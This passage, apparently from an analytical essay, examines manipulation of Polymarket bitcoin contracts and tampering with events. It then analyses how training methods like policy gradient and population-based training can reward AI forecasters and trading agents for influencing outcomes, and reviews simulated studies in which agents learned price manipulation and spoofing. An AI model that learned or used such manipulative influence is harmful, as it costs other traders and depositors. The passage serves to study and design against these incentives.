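They used the launch as a natural experiment, comparing the eight weeks after it with 100 days in the summer and early autumn of 2025, before Polymarket had any contracts of this kind. After the launch, net order flow on Binance (purchases minus sales) rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window relative to the first 250 seconds. Price movements in those ten seconds were 15% larger. About a tenth of the final movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which did not happen in the earlier data. If the late orders had reflected real news about bitcoin, the price should not have reversed.

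The pattern was strongest when a push could most affect the outcome, in the roughly 6% of windows where the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. The jump in order flow was about 3.9 times as large in these windows as in the others, and about a quarter of the price movement reversed.

A manipulator could push a large market to win bets in a small one, because they would only have to outweigh other traders for a few seconds. In the median window, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and 3.15 million dollars of bitcoin on Binance. Bitcoin's median change over a whole window was only 6.6 basis points, so a push of a few basis points could decide a close bet.

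Dai and colleagues measured the push in each window by dividing net order flow in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same window. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. These windows were more common at night and on weekends, when the same amount of money moves the price further. The table shows how often the less likely side won when a push favored it.

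| Price of the favored side ten seconds before the end | Less likely side won after a push in its favor | Less likely side won in normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90 cents or more | 34% | 1% |

The last row includes 304 windows with a push against a nearly certain winner. Someone who bought the other side at 10 cents and won a third of the time would more than triple her money on average.

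A large enough order can reverse the result of a bet whatever the reason it was placed, so these percentages don't show that anyone was trading to win a bet. Better evidence of that motive is that the orders first appeared when the contract did, came mostly when they could change the result, and moved the price only briefly.

### Who gained, and whether they meant to

Dai and colleagues classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated windows and gained at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both conditions. These wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and about $90,000 in all the others. Market makers on Polymarket lost $0.6 million in the manipulated windows, and everyone else lost $7.6 million. These figures leave out fees and anything the manipulators lost on Binance.

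Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they identify wallets by their profits and don't observe intent. Some of the 821 may have been lucky. They didn't make much money in other windows, but this doesn't rule out luck, because lucky traders would also roughly break even there. The total gain ranges from 4.1 to 10.0 million dollars under looser or stricter conditions, but every version of the rule selects winners. The public record also doesn't connect any wallet to the orders on Binance.

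Hedging could explain some of the late orders without any manipulation. A market maker who has sold many contracts that pay if bitcoin rises can protect himself by buying bitcoin. His purchases might push the price up enough to make the contracts pay, even though he would prefer that the price not rise.

Dai and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value hardly responds to bitcoin's price, so there should be little to hedge, yet pushes often overturned such bets. The timing also looks wrong. Market makers built up their exposure throughout the window, while the bitcoin orders came in a burst at the end. In windows with an upward push, the market makers as a group had sold about 1,350 more contracts than they bought. They could lose about 1,400 dollars on these, and Dai and colleagues argue that nobody would buy 1.7 million dollars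 of bitcoin to avoid such a loss.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the size of a hedge depends on how fast the contract's value changes with bitcoin's price, not on the maximum loss. From May to August 2026, bitcoin's return in the last ten seconds had a standard deviation of 2.1 basis points. If these returns are normally distributed, a contract at even odds gains about 19 cents for each basis point bitcoin rises. A position of 1,350 contracts would gain about 257 dollars per basis point, and offsetting that takes about 2.6 million dollars of bitcoin. In a close window, a complete hedge could therefore be larger than the observed orders. If the favored side trades at 99 cents, the hedge is only about 170,000 dollars, so hedging is a poor explanation for pushes against nearly certain winners.

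Dai and colleagues allow that hedging may account for a small part of the late orders. It makes little difference to the people on the losing side whether the trader who moved the price enough to change the outcome was a manipulator or a hedger. But the distinction matters for deciding whether traders were trying to influence the outcome, and profits alone don't show whether they were.

### The switch to an average price

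A longer contract offers one test of whether the settlement rule was to blame. Polymarket had launched a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract in October 2025 that settled the same way. When it settled, net order flow on Binance rose by only about 7%, and there was no reversal. This fits the model's prediction that a push to the price matters less when more trading comes before it.

Dai and colleagues published the first version of their study on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. In August, Polymarket provided a second test by replacing the single price readings with averages. From August 14, the five-minute contract used a 60-second average. A push in the last ten seconds moves that average only a sixth as much as it moves the final price.

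The researchers compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the change, a side priced at 90 cents or more lost 27% of the time when a push went against it, compared with 0.7% in normal windows. Afterwards, it lost 2.5% of the time after such a push and 2.0% otherwise. For the later period, they measured prices 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging began. The extra order flow in close windows and the reversal also disappeared. They found little sign that manipulators had begun to spread their orders over the whole minute.

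The profits fell even more sharply. Using the same conditions, the researchers classified 921 wallets as manipulators in the 79 days before the switch. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated windows in that period and about $8,000 in such windows afterwards.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the new rule. The researchers chose the wallets because they had made money before the switch, and some had probably just been lucky, so their average profit would have fallen even under the old rule. Only 323 of the 921 traded afterwards, and the publicity may have deterred some of the others. The change in how often pushes overturned bets is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on choosing successful wallets.

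The later data also suggest the original label was too broad. Under the new rule, 6.2% of windows still had late orders large enough to count as manipulated, compared with 10.3% just before the switch. If the remaining large orders were mostly ordinary trades, many of the windows Dai and colleagues earlier labeled as manipulated were probably ordinary too.

### Acting outside the market

A trader could win a bet on the temperature in Paris by warming the thermometer used to settle it, which is much easier than warming the city. According to Euronews (2026), Polymarket reportedly settled such bets on a single sensor near Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 6, 2026, the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes and passed 22°C, which did not match data from other sources. DL News reported a second spike on April 15 and said a handful of new Polymarket accounts had won large bets on the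 two days. Betting volume on each day was more than twice the usual level for Paris that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

Météo-France, the national weather agency, had technicians inspect the station and then complained to the airport police. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim quote the agency's statement about the "tampering of an automated data processing system" in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. A story that someone used a hair dryer was only a rumor. The complaint shows that the agency believed someone had tampered with its equipment, but doesn't prove that the winning bettors did it.

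A person who records an event can be as tempting a target as a sensor. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he rewrote an article about an Iranian missile strike. They had bet on a Polymarket contract that depended on what had happened. The threats might have changed the account that others used to settle the bet, even though they couldn't change where the missile had landed.

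The best-documented attempt to change an event involved stock options rather than a prediction market. On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund, injuring a player and a police officer. The man who planted them had bought put options on the club's shares, so he would profit if the share price fell. In November 2018, a court in Dortmund convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Like the investor whose interview could start a bank run, he could hope to move the price without making large trades.

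These cases show that people will interfere with events and with those who record them, but not how often. A rate can't be calculated because nobody counts all the people who held a position on something they could have changed, including those who left it alone.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because police and journalists are more likely to notice crude attempts than subtle ones. Police investigate bombs, and meteorologists notice strange temperature readings. But an employee who bets against a project and then works a little more slowly may leave no evidence, and if the project is late, she will look like a good forecaster. A count of known cases would therefore depend as much on how easily attempts are detected as on how many there are.

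Polymarket's Bitcoin contract is unusual because it repeats 288 times a day and leaves a public record of every trade. Dai and colleagues could therefore compare thousands of windows, including those in which nothing unusual happened. But they could count only large late orders and profitable wallets, so they couldn't say what share of the people able to push the price chose to do so.

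## Training objectives that reward influence and those that ignore it

The bettors in the previous section could work out for themselves that changing an event would be profitable. An AI forecaster or trading agent gets its behavior from training, so whether it learns to influence events depends partly on the formula for each training update. Some procedures use the whole derivative of the expected score, including the influence term, while others use only the accuracy term.

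### Three ways to train the newspaper's model

Suppose the newspaper replaces its forecaster with a model that announces one number p for each of many similar banks. As before, announcing p makes the probability of a run f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. The newspaper scores each forecast by its squared error after depositors have reacted to it.

It could train the model by gradient descent on the observed outcomes. When a bank's year ends, the outcome y is 1 if there was a run and 0 if there wasn't. With y held fixed, the derivative of the loss (p − y)² is 2(p − y). A step against it, with learning rate η, gives

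p ← p + 2η(y − p).

Because y equals 1 with probability f(p), the average change is 2η(f(p) − p), which is η times the accuracy term. The depositors' reaction affects the data, but the update is computed as if y did not depend on the forecast. The forecast therefore settles around 0.60, as it did under repeated retraining.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. In a policy-gradient method, the model varies its reports at random, and the update makes reports that scored well more likely. Let each report x be a random draw from a bell curve with mean p and a small standard deviation s. The score is R = −(x − y)², and the update is

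p ← p + ηR(x − p)/s².

This update uses the whole score, which reflects everything the report did, including its effect on depositors. For example, reports of 0.55 have an expected squared error of 0.244 and reports of 0.65 have one of 0.238, so a model centered on 0.60 moves up. The average change is

η[2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p)],

which includes the influence term and is zero at p = 0.675. The model can reach that forecast without knowing the reaction function, or even that depositors exist.

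The newspaper could also choose between finished models by their live loss. Suppose one model forecasts 0.60 and the other 0.675. The newspaper publishes each model's forecasts for half the banks, then keeps the model with the lower average loss. With enough banks, it keeps the 0.675 model, which has an expected loss of 0.23775 instead of 0.24. This method rewards influence because it scores each model on outcomes that the model's own forecasts helped to bring about. If the newspaper scored both models on the same outcomes, it would choose the 0.60 model, whichever forecast it had published.

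Each bank either has a run or doesn't, so average losses are noisy. The newspaper would need about 30,000 banks under each model for the expected difference in average loss, 0.00225, to be twice its standard error. With a few hundred, its choice of model would depend mostly on chance.

The common practice of saving versions of a model during training and keeping the best one can also introduce selection. Suppose the newspaper trains by gradient descent from a starting forecast of 0.80, saves the model at regular intervals, and then keeps the saved version with the lowest expected live loss. The forecast passes through 0.675 on its way down to 0.60, and the newspaper keeps the version at 0.675. If training had started at 0.50, the forecast would have approached 0.60 from below, and the newspaper would have kept the last version.

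None of the three procedures rewards influence if the outcomes come from old records. In years when the newspaper published nothing, the probability of a run was 0.50, and the model's current forecasts cannot change what happened in those years.

| Procedure | Forecast after training on old records | Forecast after training on live outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on outcomes | 0.50 | 0.60 |
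| Policy gradient | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Selection among finished models | 0.50 | 0.675 |

### Live scoring and self-fulfilling forecasts

Scoring predictions after people have acted on them can reward a forecast that is not self-fulfilling. In this example, the two procedures that reward influence settle at 0.675, which overstates the probability of a run. Only gradient descent, which ignores influence, ends at the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.60.

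A model can nevertheless do harm under gradient descent. With the reaction function f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true. If the model starts at 0.65, runs are slightly more common than it predicts, so the update raises the forecast, which makes runs more common still. The forecast climbs to 0.9, and depositors face more runs even though no update rewarded the model for causing them.

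A model that starts at 0.55 would drift down to 0.1, where the bank is fairly safe, because runs at that starting forecast are slightly less common than it predicts. Policy gradient with small random variations would take the same model up to 1, where a run is nearly certain, because the influence term outweighs the accuracy term. The outcomes differ even though both procedures use the same loss and the same depositors.

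### A graphical test for the influence term

Causal influence diagrams are a quick way to check whether an influence term can exist. Each diagram has a node for every decision, event and payoff, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. For the newspaper's forecast, one arrow runs from the report to the score, because the score depends on the number announced. A longer path runs from the report to the depositors, then to the bank run, and then to the score.

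*Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what an agent would gain by using its decision to control a variable. For a single decision, the graphical test is whether a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to the payoff. The bank run passes this test because the forecast can affect the run, and the run affects the forecaster's payoff. A comet's return fails because no arrow leads from the forecast to the comet. The bank run also fails if the forecaster earns a flat salary, because no arrow then leads from the run to the pay.

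The test corresponds to the two factors of the influence term. The path from the report to the run represents the slope f′(p), and the arrow from the run to the score represents the position. The influence term is zero if either is missing, and it can still be zero when both are present, as it is for a report of exactly 0.5. The diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but the size and direction of an incentive have to be calculated.

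In an earlier version of the theory, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an "intervention incentive", which exists if the agent would gain from being able to set a variable at will. Someone who holds contracts on a comet has this incentive, even though she can't influence the comet. The paper used the word "control" only for variables that the agent can influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objects that the 2019 definition still includes events an agent cannot feasibly bring about. For example, the newspaper's forecaster would score perfectly if she could make a run certain by announcing it, but she can raise its probability to at most 0.72.

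The arrows in the diagrams must show causes. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that fit exactly the same probabilities, but only one diagram in each pair shows the incentives correctly. Suppose the newspaper's forecasts and bank runs had always moved together. Depositors might be reacting to the newspaper, or both might be reacting to the bank's accounts. The influence term would exist only in the first case, and an archive of forecasts and outcomes might not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

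To apply the test to training, the diagram has to show what the update takes into account. Under gradient descent on observed outcomes, the report affects the run, but the update's derivative omits that effect, so the diagram should have no arrow from the report to the run. Policy gradient does account for the effect, so its diagram keeps the arrow. A single diagram of the deployed model would therefore not distinguish a model that settles at 0.60 from one that settles at 0.675.

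### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

A diagram may also leave out a second procedure that selects among the models being trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the effect of adding such a procedure. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the learner's measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up that behavior even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed otherwise. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because its data are poor or its capacity is small. The incentive to announce 0.675 is present whenever the newspaper scores live forecasts, but it is hidden from gradient descent and revealed to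 the other two procedures. Krueger and colleagues object that work on influence diagrams identifies which incentives are present, but not whether they are hidden or revealed.

The experiments used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its usual way, while an outer loop selects among them. After a set number of steps, the outer loop replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, including their learned parameters. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate and repeats the process.

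One test was a prediction problem with two random targets, both with mean zero, so the best honest prediction for each was 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the first target removed all the variance of the second at the next step. If both targets have variance 1, this strategy adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first target and subtracts 1 from the later error on the second. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned it, but those trained with population-based training often did, especially when populations were large and selection was frequent.

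The other test was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises the current reward by half a point, and cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. It learned to defect when they used policy gradient alone, but often learned to cooperate when they added population-based training.

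The outer loop can reward cooperation by evaluating learners over several steps. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a policy-gradient outer loop, cooperation appeared only if that loop evaluated learners over more than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with selection after every step. They suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher reward when learners are compared.

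A similar correlation affected one method that had no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and the version tested counted only the current reward and chose a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, most of its experience consists of cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −1/2. Its estimates therefore attribute an effect of the previous move to the current one, so counting only the current reward does not always stop an agent from choosing actions that raise later rewards.

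Optimizing only the current forecast's score would not help the newspaper, because a forecast of a bank run changes the outcome that determines that score. A policy-gradient learner trained this way still settles at 0.675. In Krueger's tests, by contrast, an action changes a later reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which showing someone an article increased her interest in its topic and could make her more or less likely to return. They ran 20 trials with populations of 20 learners. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and produced larger changes in people's interests and in who used the service. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

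A better recommender might change its audience more just because it learns faster, so the experiment compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Above 60% it caused more, which is better evidence that selection favored the change itself. The simulation had the effect on users built in, so the results don't show how strong that effect is on a real platform.

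Another experiment rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's earlier actions benefited a different learner. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although learners in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when selection took place after every step. It didn't work well in the recommender.

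### What the training of trading agents rewards

A trading agent's reward is its profit, which depends on its positions and on prices and events. Training can reward the agent for changing a price or event only if that price or event can respond to its actions during training.

| Training method | What responds to the agent | Influence that raises its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prices and outcomes | Nothing | None |
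| Simulator without price impact | Nothing | None |
| Simulator with price impact | Simulated prices, and any simulated traders or events that depend on them | Only effects that the designer included |
| Reinforcement learning on live profit | Real prices, traders and events | Any effect of actions the agent tries, if it adds to the profit counted |
| Keeping the strategies with the highest live profit | Real prices, traders and events | Any such effect, even if each strategy learned from recorded prices |

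An agent trained on recorded prices can still learn to profit from other people's influence. From Polymarket's records before August 2026, it could learn that a late surge in bitcoin purchases often decides the five-minute contract, and buy the side the surge favors. Its reward would come from predicting the surge, because its own orders can't change the recorded prices.

Training on live data doesn't by itself reward influence. Suppose a firm trains a price forecaster by gradient descent on live prices and lets a fixed rule place the orders. Each update is computed as if the price were fixed, even if the firm's own orders moved it. In the newspaper's prediction market, which opens at 0.50, an agent trained with such updates would move the price to 0.60. An agent trained by policy gradient on its live profit would move it to 0.675. An agent trained only on outcomes from years without a published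 forecast would leave it at 0.50.

Training on live profit rewards an agent only for influence it can exert through its available actions. If the agent can only trade, training can reward it for alarming depositors through the market price, but not for spreading a rumor. If it can also post messages, and its messages vary, training will reinforce a profitable post that frightens depositors just as it reinforces a well-timed purchase.

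Whether training encourages influence also depends on whose profit the reward counts. In the earlier bitcoin example, pushing the price lost money on bitcoin but gained more on the contracts. Suppose one program trades bitcoin and another trades the contracts. Training discourages the bitcoin program from pushing the price if each program is rewarded for its own profit, but encourages it if both are rewarded for the firm's total profit. The accounting period matters too. If the reward counts only the next few seconds, it includes the cost of buying now to raise a later price but not the later gain, so training discourages the purchase.

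A firm can select for influence even when its training objective ignores it. It might train hundreds of strategies on old prices, run them all with real money and keep those that earn the most. No strategy would have learned to influence outcomes in training, but some would happen to do so, and the firm would keep those that earned more as a result.

How quickly this happens depends on the size of the effect. The firm would need about 30,000 settled markets at each price target to tell 0.675 from 0.60 by profit, the same number as for the forecasts. When late bitcoin orders favored a long shot on Polymarket, the long shot won 34% of the time instead of 1%. If an agent's own pushes worked that well, the expected difference would be twice its standard error after about nine windows with a push and nine without.

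### Trading agents in simulated markets

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) compared training an AI trader with and without price impact. The simulated stock market had 900 ordinary traders, who bought and sold according to the stock's fundamental value, its recent price trend and random noise. The AI trader could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. A genetic algorithm kept the 400 most profitable of 10,000 complete trading plans, replaced the others by recombining and mutating those 400, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

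When the AI trader's orders moved prices, the best plan was to buy heavily early. The purchases raised the price, and the trend-followers kept it rising after the AI trader had nearly stopped buying. The AI trader sold to them at the higher price. When Mizuta fixed the prices so that the AI trader's orders had no effect, the same algorithm tended to buy because the price was below the fundamental value.

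That comparison is informative because only the response to the agent's orders differed. But Mizuta ran the whole experiment once and doesn't report the profit from manipulation. The ordinary traders also used the same random numbers in every simulation, so the algorithm had about 15 million attempts at a market that always reacted the same way to the same orders. It found a plan for that one market, which is much easier than learning to manipulate a market it hasn't seen.

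In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) used a market with no other traders for the agent to deceive. A formula determines how far each trade permanently moves the price, and the agent must end with no shares. The price change is proportional to the size of the trade raised to the power 0.1, so a trade twenty times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as much. A trader can therefore raise the price with twenty small purchases, then sell everything at once at close to the highest price.

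A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for 500 episodes of 21 trades each learned to buy for 20 steps and sell at the end. In 1,000 test runs at medium volatility, its average profit was 0.0005 in the model's units, and the probability of an average this far from zero by chance was about 0.01. It made the same average profit at low volatility, with stronger statistical evidence. At high volatility, the average was 0.0011, but the results were too noisy to distinguish it from zero.

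For comparison, Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated the price formula from simulated orders and calculated the best strategy from the estimates. With 5,000 orders, this strategy earned an average of 0.0001 at medium volatility and 0.0013 at low volatility. With 500 orders, it lost money on average at every volatility level because errors in the estimates led to bad trades. With limited data at medium volatility, the learning agent did better, even though it had no formula for how trades move prices.

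This is weaker evidence of learned influence than it appears. The reward at each step was the price times the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost, so buying raised the reward directly even though it costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues attribute the agent's choice to buy first to this formula. When they reversed the sign of the formula's first term, the agent learned to sell first and buy back later. The agent made money either way, because selling first is equally profitable in this market. But an agent that followed the immediate reward would buy even if its purchases had no lasting effect on the price. Retraining the agent without that effect would show how much of its strategy depends on influence.

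The opportunity for profitable manipulation also comes from the assumed formula. If a trade's permanent effect on price were proportional to its size and the coefficients stayed the same, every round trip in the model would lose money on average, so training could not produce a profitable manipulation strategy.

Real order data provide a partial check on such assumptions. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) studies spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing a large order she intends to cancel. If she wants to buy, she places a large sell order. Other traders take it as a sign that the price will fall and hurry to sell, which makes her genuine buy order more likely to go through.

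In one model, a market maker hands her trading to an algorithm. The algorithm has no separate action for spoofing, but it can do the same thing by placing a large order and then one on the opposite side. The analysis identifies when this sequence is part of the most profitable strategy, after a penalty for holding too many or too few shares. The results apply to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of this kind, so they describe what successful training would produce and don't depend on a particular training run.

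For every Nasdaq stock studied, spoofing was optimal over some range of the market maker's aversion to inventory risk. That range narrows as the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks, and the market maker spoofs more often when she is less averse to the risk. In April 2023, immediate sell orders for Apple shares arrived about ten times as often when offers to sell dominated the order book as when offers to buy did. For Microsoft, they arrived less than twice as often.

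These rates don't show what a fake order would do. If bad news leads people both to post offers to sell and to sell immediately, a spoofer who posts fake offers won't necessarily cause immediate selling. Cartea and colleagues find that their conditions still hold when a fake order doesn't always tilt the book, as long as it has a meaningful chance of doing so. Whether other traders respond to a fake tilt as they do to a real one is a separate causal question, and the profits of an algorithm that traded live would reflect the answer.

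In these three studies, the manipulator profits in the market it manipulates. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), the manipulator also has holdings outside that market. Their value depends on a benchmark, much as the value of a Polymarket contract on bitcoin depends on bitcoin's price. The benchmark is a reference price calculated from trades in the simulated market. Some versions of the manipulator follow simple fixed strategies, and others learn by deep reinforcement learning. The other traders have no stake in the benchmark.

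The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly on its outside holdings. The traders' combined gains from trading in the market fell, but their total gains rose once Shearer and Rauterberg included the manipulator's benefit from the benchmark. Under what they call natural assumptions, people with the opposite holdings lose. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a trader changing an outcome to win a bet, because the manipulator accepts a loss in the market to benefit a position outside it. But the manipulator had that position from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would acquire one to exploit its influence.

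Researchers can also include manipulation among the actions an agent can choose. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, the agent in a 2016 version chose among predefined honest and manipulative actions. Such a model can show when manipulation is profitable, but not whether an agent would discover it unaided.

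A simulator can show only the channels of influence that its designers built into it. Mizuta's agent exploited trend-followers because the market contained them, and Shearer and Rauterberg's could move a benchmark because they had included one. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, adds a channel outside the order book, a social media feed that other simulated traders read and the trading agent can post to through a language model. None of these markets contains a bank whose depositors watch the price, so an agent that never causes a bank run in them has had no opportunity to. If a designer added depositors, the reward for frightening them would depend on how strongly the designer assumed they would react.

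## Designs meant to remove the incentive

Polymarket made influence less effective when it began to settle its Bitcoin contracts on average prices. A developer can instead leave a forecaster's influence intact and change what the forecaster gains from it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for systems that answer questions. Each has a rough equivalent for trading agents, though the equivalent usually gives less protection.

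### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they keep the answer hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known.

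Suppose erasures happen with probability e, and a bank run has probability 0.50 when the newspaper publishes nothing. The expected penalty for a report of p is then

e[(p − 0.50)² + 0.25],

which is lowest at 0.50. The influence term is zero because depositors never see p in the cases that count. The oracle may know perfectly well that a published forecast would frighten them, but it earns nothing by frightening them. The argument holds however intelligent the oracle is, provided it can't manipulate the automatic scoring system.

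Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in their company experiment, where a published forecast changes the profit it predicts. They trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies with unread profits from 0 to 25. The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero, but its published forecasts were still too low by 30% of the unread profit. For example, it forecasts 6 for a company that then earns 7.8, although the self-consistent forecast is 10.5. The mean squared error of the published forecasts is about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often.

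Heitzig objects that such answers describe a world in which nobody reads them, a premise that anyone reading one knows is false. The newspaper's readers would see a forecast of 0.50 when the run has probability 0.57. That's a serious defect for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw her money, but less serious for someone deciding whether to intervene. The 2014 Ebola projection estimated what would happen without further intervention, and governments needed roughly that number to decide how much to do.

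The design also restricts what people can ask. Someone must be able to check the outcome after an erasure, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets about one training case per hundred questions. The operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because if they read its answer, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had seen a forecast.

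A trading firm could copy the design by holding back some of its agent's orders at random. It would reward the agent only for the held-back orders, based on what they would have earned at the prices and outcomes that occurred without them. In the newspaper's prediction market, which opens at 0.50, depositors see the opening price when the firm holds an order back, and the run has probability 0.57. The agent therefore learns to move the price to 0.57. When the firm sends the order, the probability rises to 0.591, but the agent's reward doesn't include the profit from that rise.

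The firm would have to hold back all of the agent's orders on an event or none of them. Otherwise, the agent's live orders in the morning could change the outcome that determines the payoff of an order held back in the afternoon. Other agents at the firm could cause the same problem by trading on the event while that order was on hold, much as a second oracle does.

### Forecasting the outcome of each response

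The newspaper could instead publish a separate forecast for each action the regulator might take. A forecast of 0.7 if the regulator stays out and 0.2 if it steps in is correct in either case, whereas no single number was correct for the regulator who steps in once the published probability reaches 0.5.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when this solution is available. Their theorem shows that someone who knows which variables affect which, but not how strongly, can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the response blocks every causal path from the forecast to the outcome. If it does, the outcome is forecast-invariant, meaning that the forecast has no further effect on it once the response is fixed. The correct forecast is then the outcome's probability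 given each response.

If depositors also react directly to the published numbers, the forecast can still affect the outcome even when it is conditioned on the regulator's response. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant but not each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what she orders.

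A forecaster may also gain by lying about an option that nobody then takes, because that forecast is never tested. Suppose the regulator can rescue the bank with a loan, which would succeed with probability 0.50, or a merger, which would succeed with probability 0.25, and chooses whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator chooses the loan, and her expected Brier score is −0.25. If she instead forecasts 0.20 for the loan and 0.25 for the merger, the regulator chooses the merger, and her expected score rises to about −0.19 because the merger's outcome is easier to predict. The success probabilities come from an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010).

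Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent this if it treats all options and outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Boeken and colleagues show more broadly that if the response can depend on the forecasts in any way, the familiar scoring rules don't even guarantee honest forecasts about the option that people take. For example, a regulator who chose the less predictable plan whenever the forecasts were correct would give the forecaster a reason to make them incorrect.

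In 2011, Chen and co-authors proposed a remedy for decision markets, where people trade on the results of each option before someone chooses one. The decision-maker chooses at random, giving every option some chance, and divides each trader's score by the chance the chosen option had. If an option with a 1% chance is chosen, the score is multiplied by 100. Every option therefore counts equally on average, and traders can't improve their average score by making one option more likely to be chosen.

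| Forecasts for loan and merger | Plan with the higher forecast | Expected score if the regulator always takes that plan | Expected score with random choice and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 | Loan | −0.2500 | −0.4375 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | Merger | −0.1875 | −0.5275 |

Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random. A regulator, for example, would be unlikely to choose the worse of two rescue plans one time in a hundred just to give a forecaster a reason to predict its results honestly. Making the probability of the bad option tiny doesn't help much, because a model would then need an enormous amount of training data.

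Oesterheld and Conitzer suggested in 2020 that the decision-maker pay the forecaster in proportion to how well the decision turns out. The forecaster would then want the regulator to choose the loan. She would still gain by influencing the choice, but in the direction the regulator wants. But someone has to put a value on every outcome, including those nobody anticipated.

Boeken and colleagues offer another solution for forecasts that cover several similar cases. Suppose the newspaper announces p for n independent banks, and a share m of them suffer runs. It charges the forecaster

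(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The expected charge is (f(p) − p)², her squared inaccuracy, without the uncertainty term that made influencing the outcome profitable. With the reaction function 0.42 + 0.3p, her best report is 0.60 instead of 0.675. The theorems by Oesterheld's group don't rule out this design because they concern payments that depend on a single outcome. The design needs only two banks, and the outcome can depend on the forecast.

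But if one bank's run sets off another's, the formula no longer removes the right amount of uncertainty. If forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be self-fulfilling, each has an expected charge of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer or avoid 0.9.

Traders in a decision market can also exploit options that the regulator doesn't choose. If the regulator rejects a plan, the market cancels all trades on it and returns the money. Suppose a trader has bought contracts on the merger's success at 15 cents, and each is worth 25 cents if the merger goes ahead. She makes 10 cents per contract only if the regulator chooses the merger, so she gains by selling loan contracts until the loan looks worse than the merger. If she succeeds, the market cancels those sales and she loses nothing on them.

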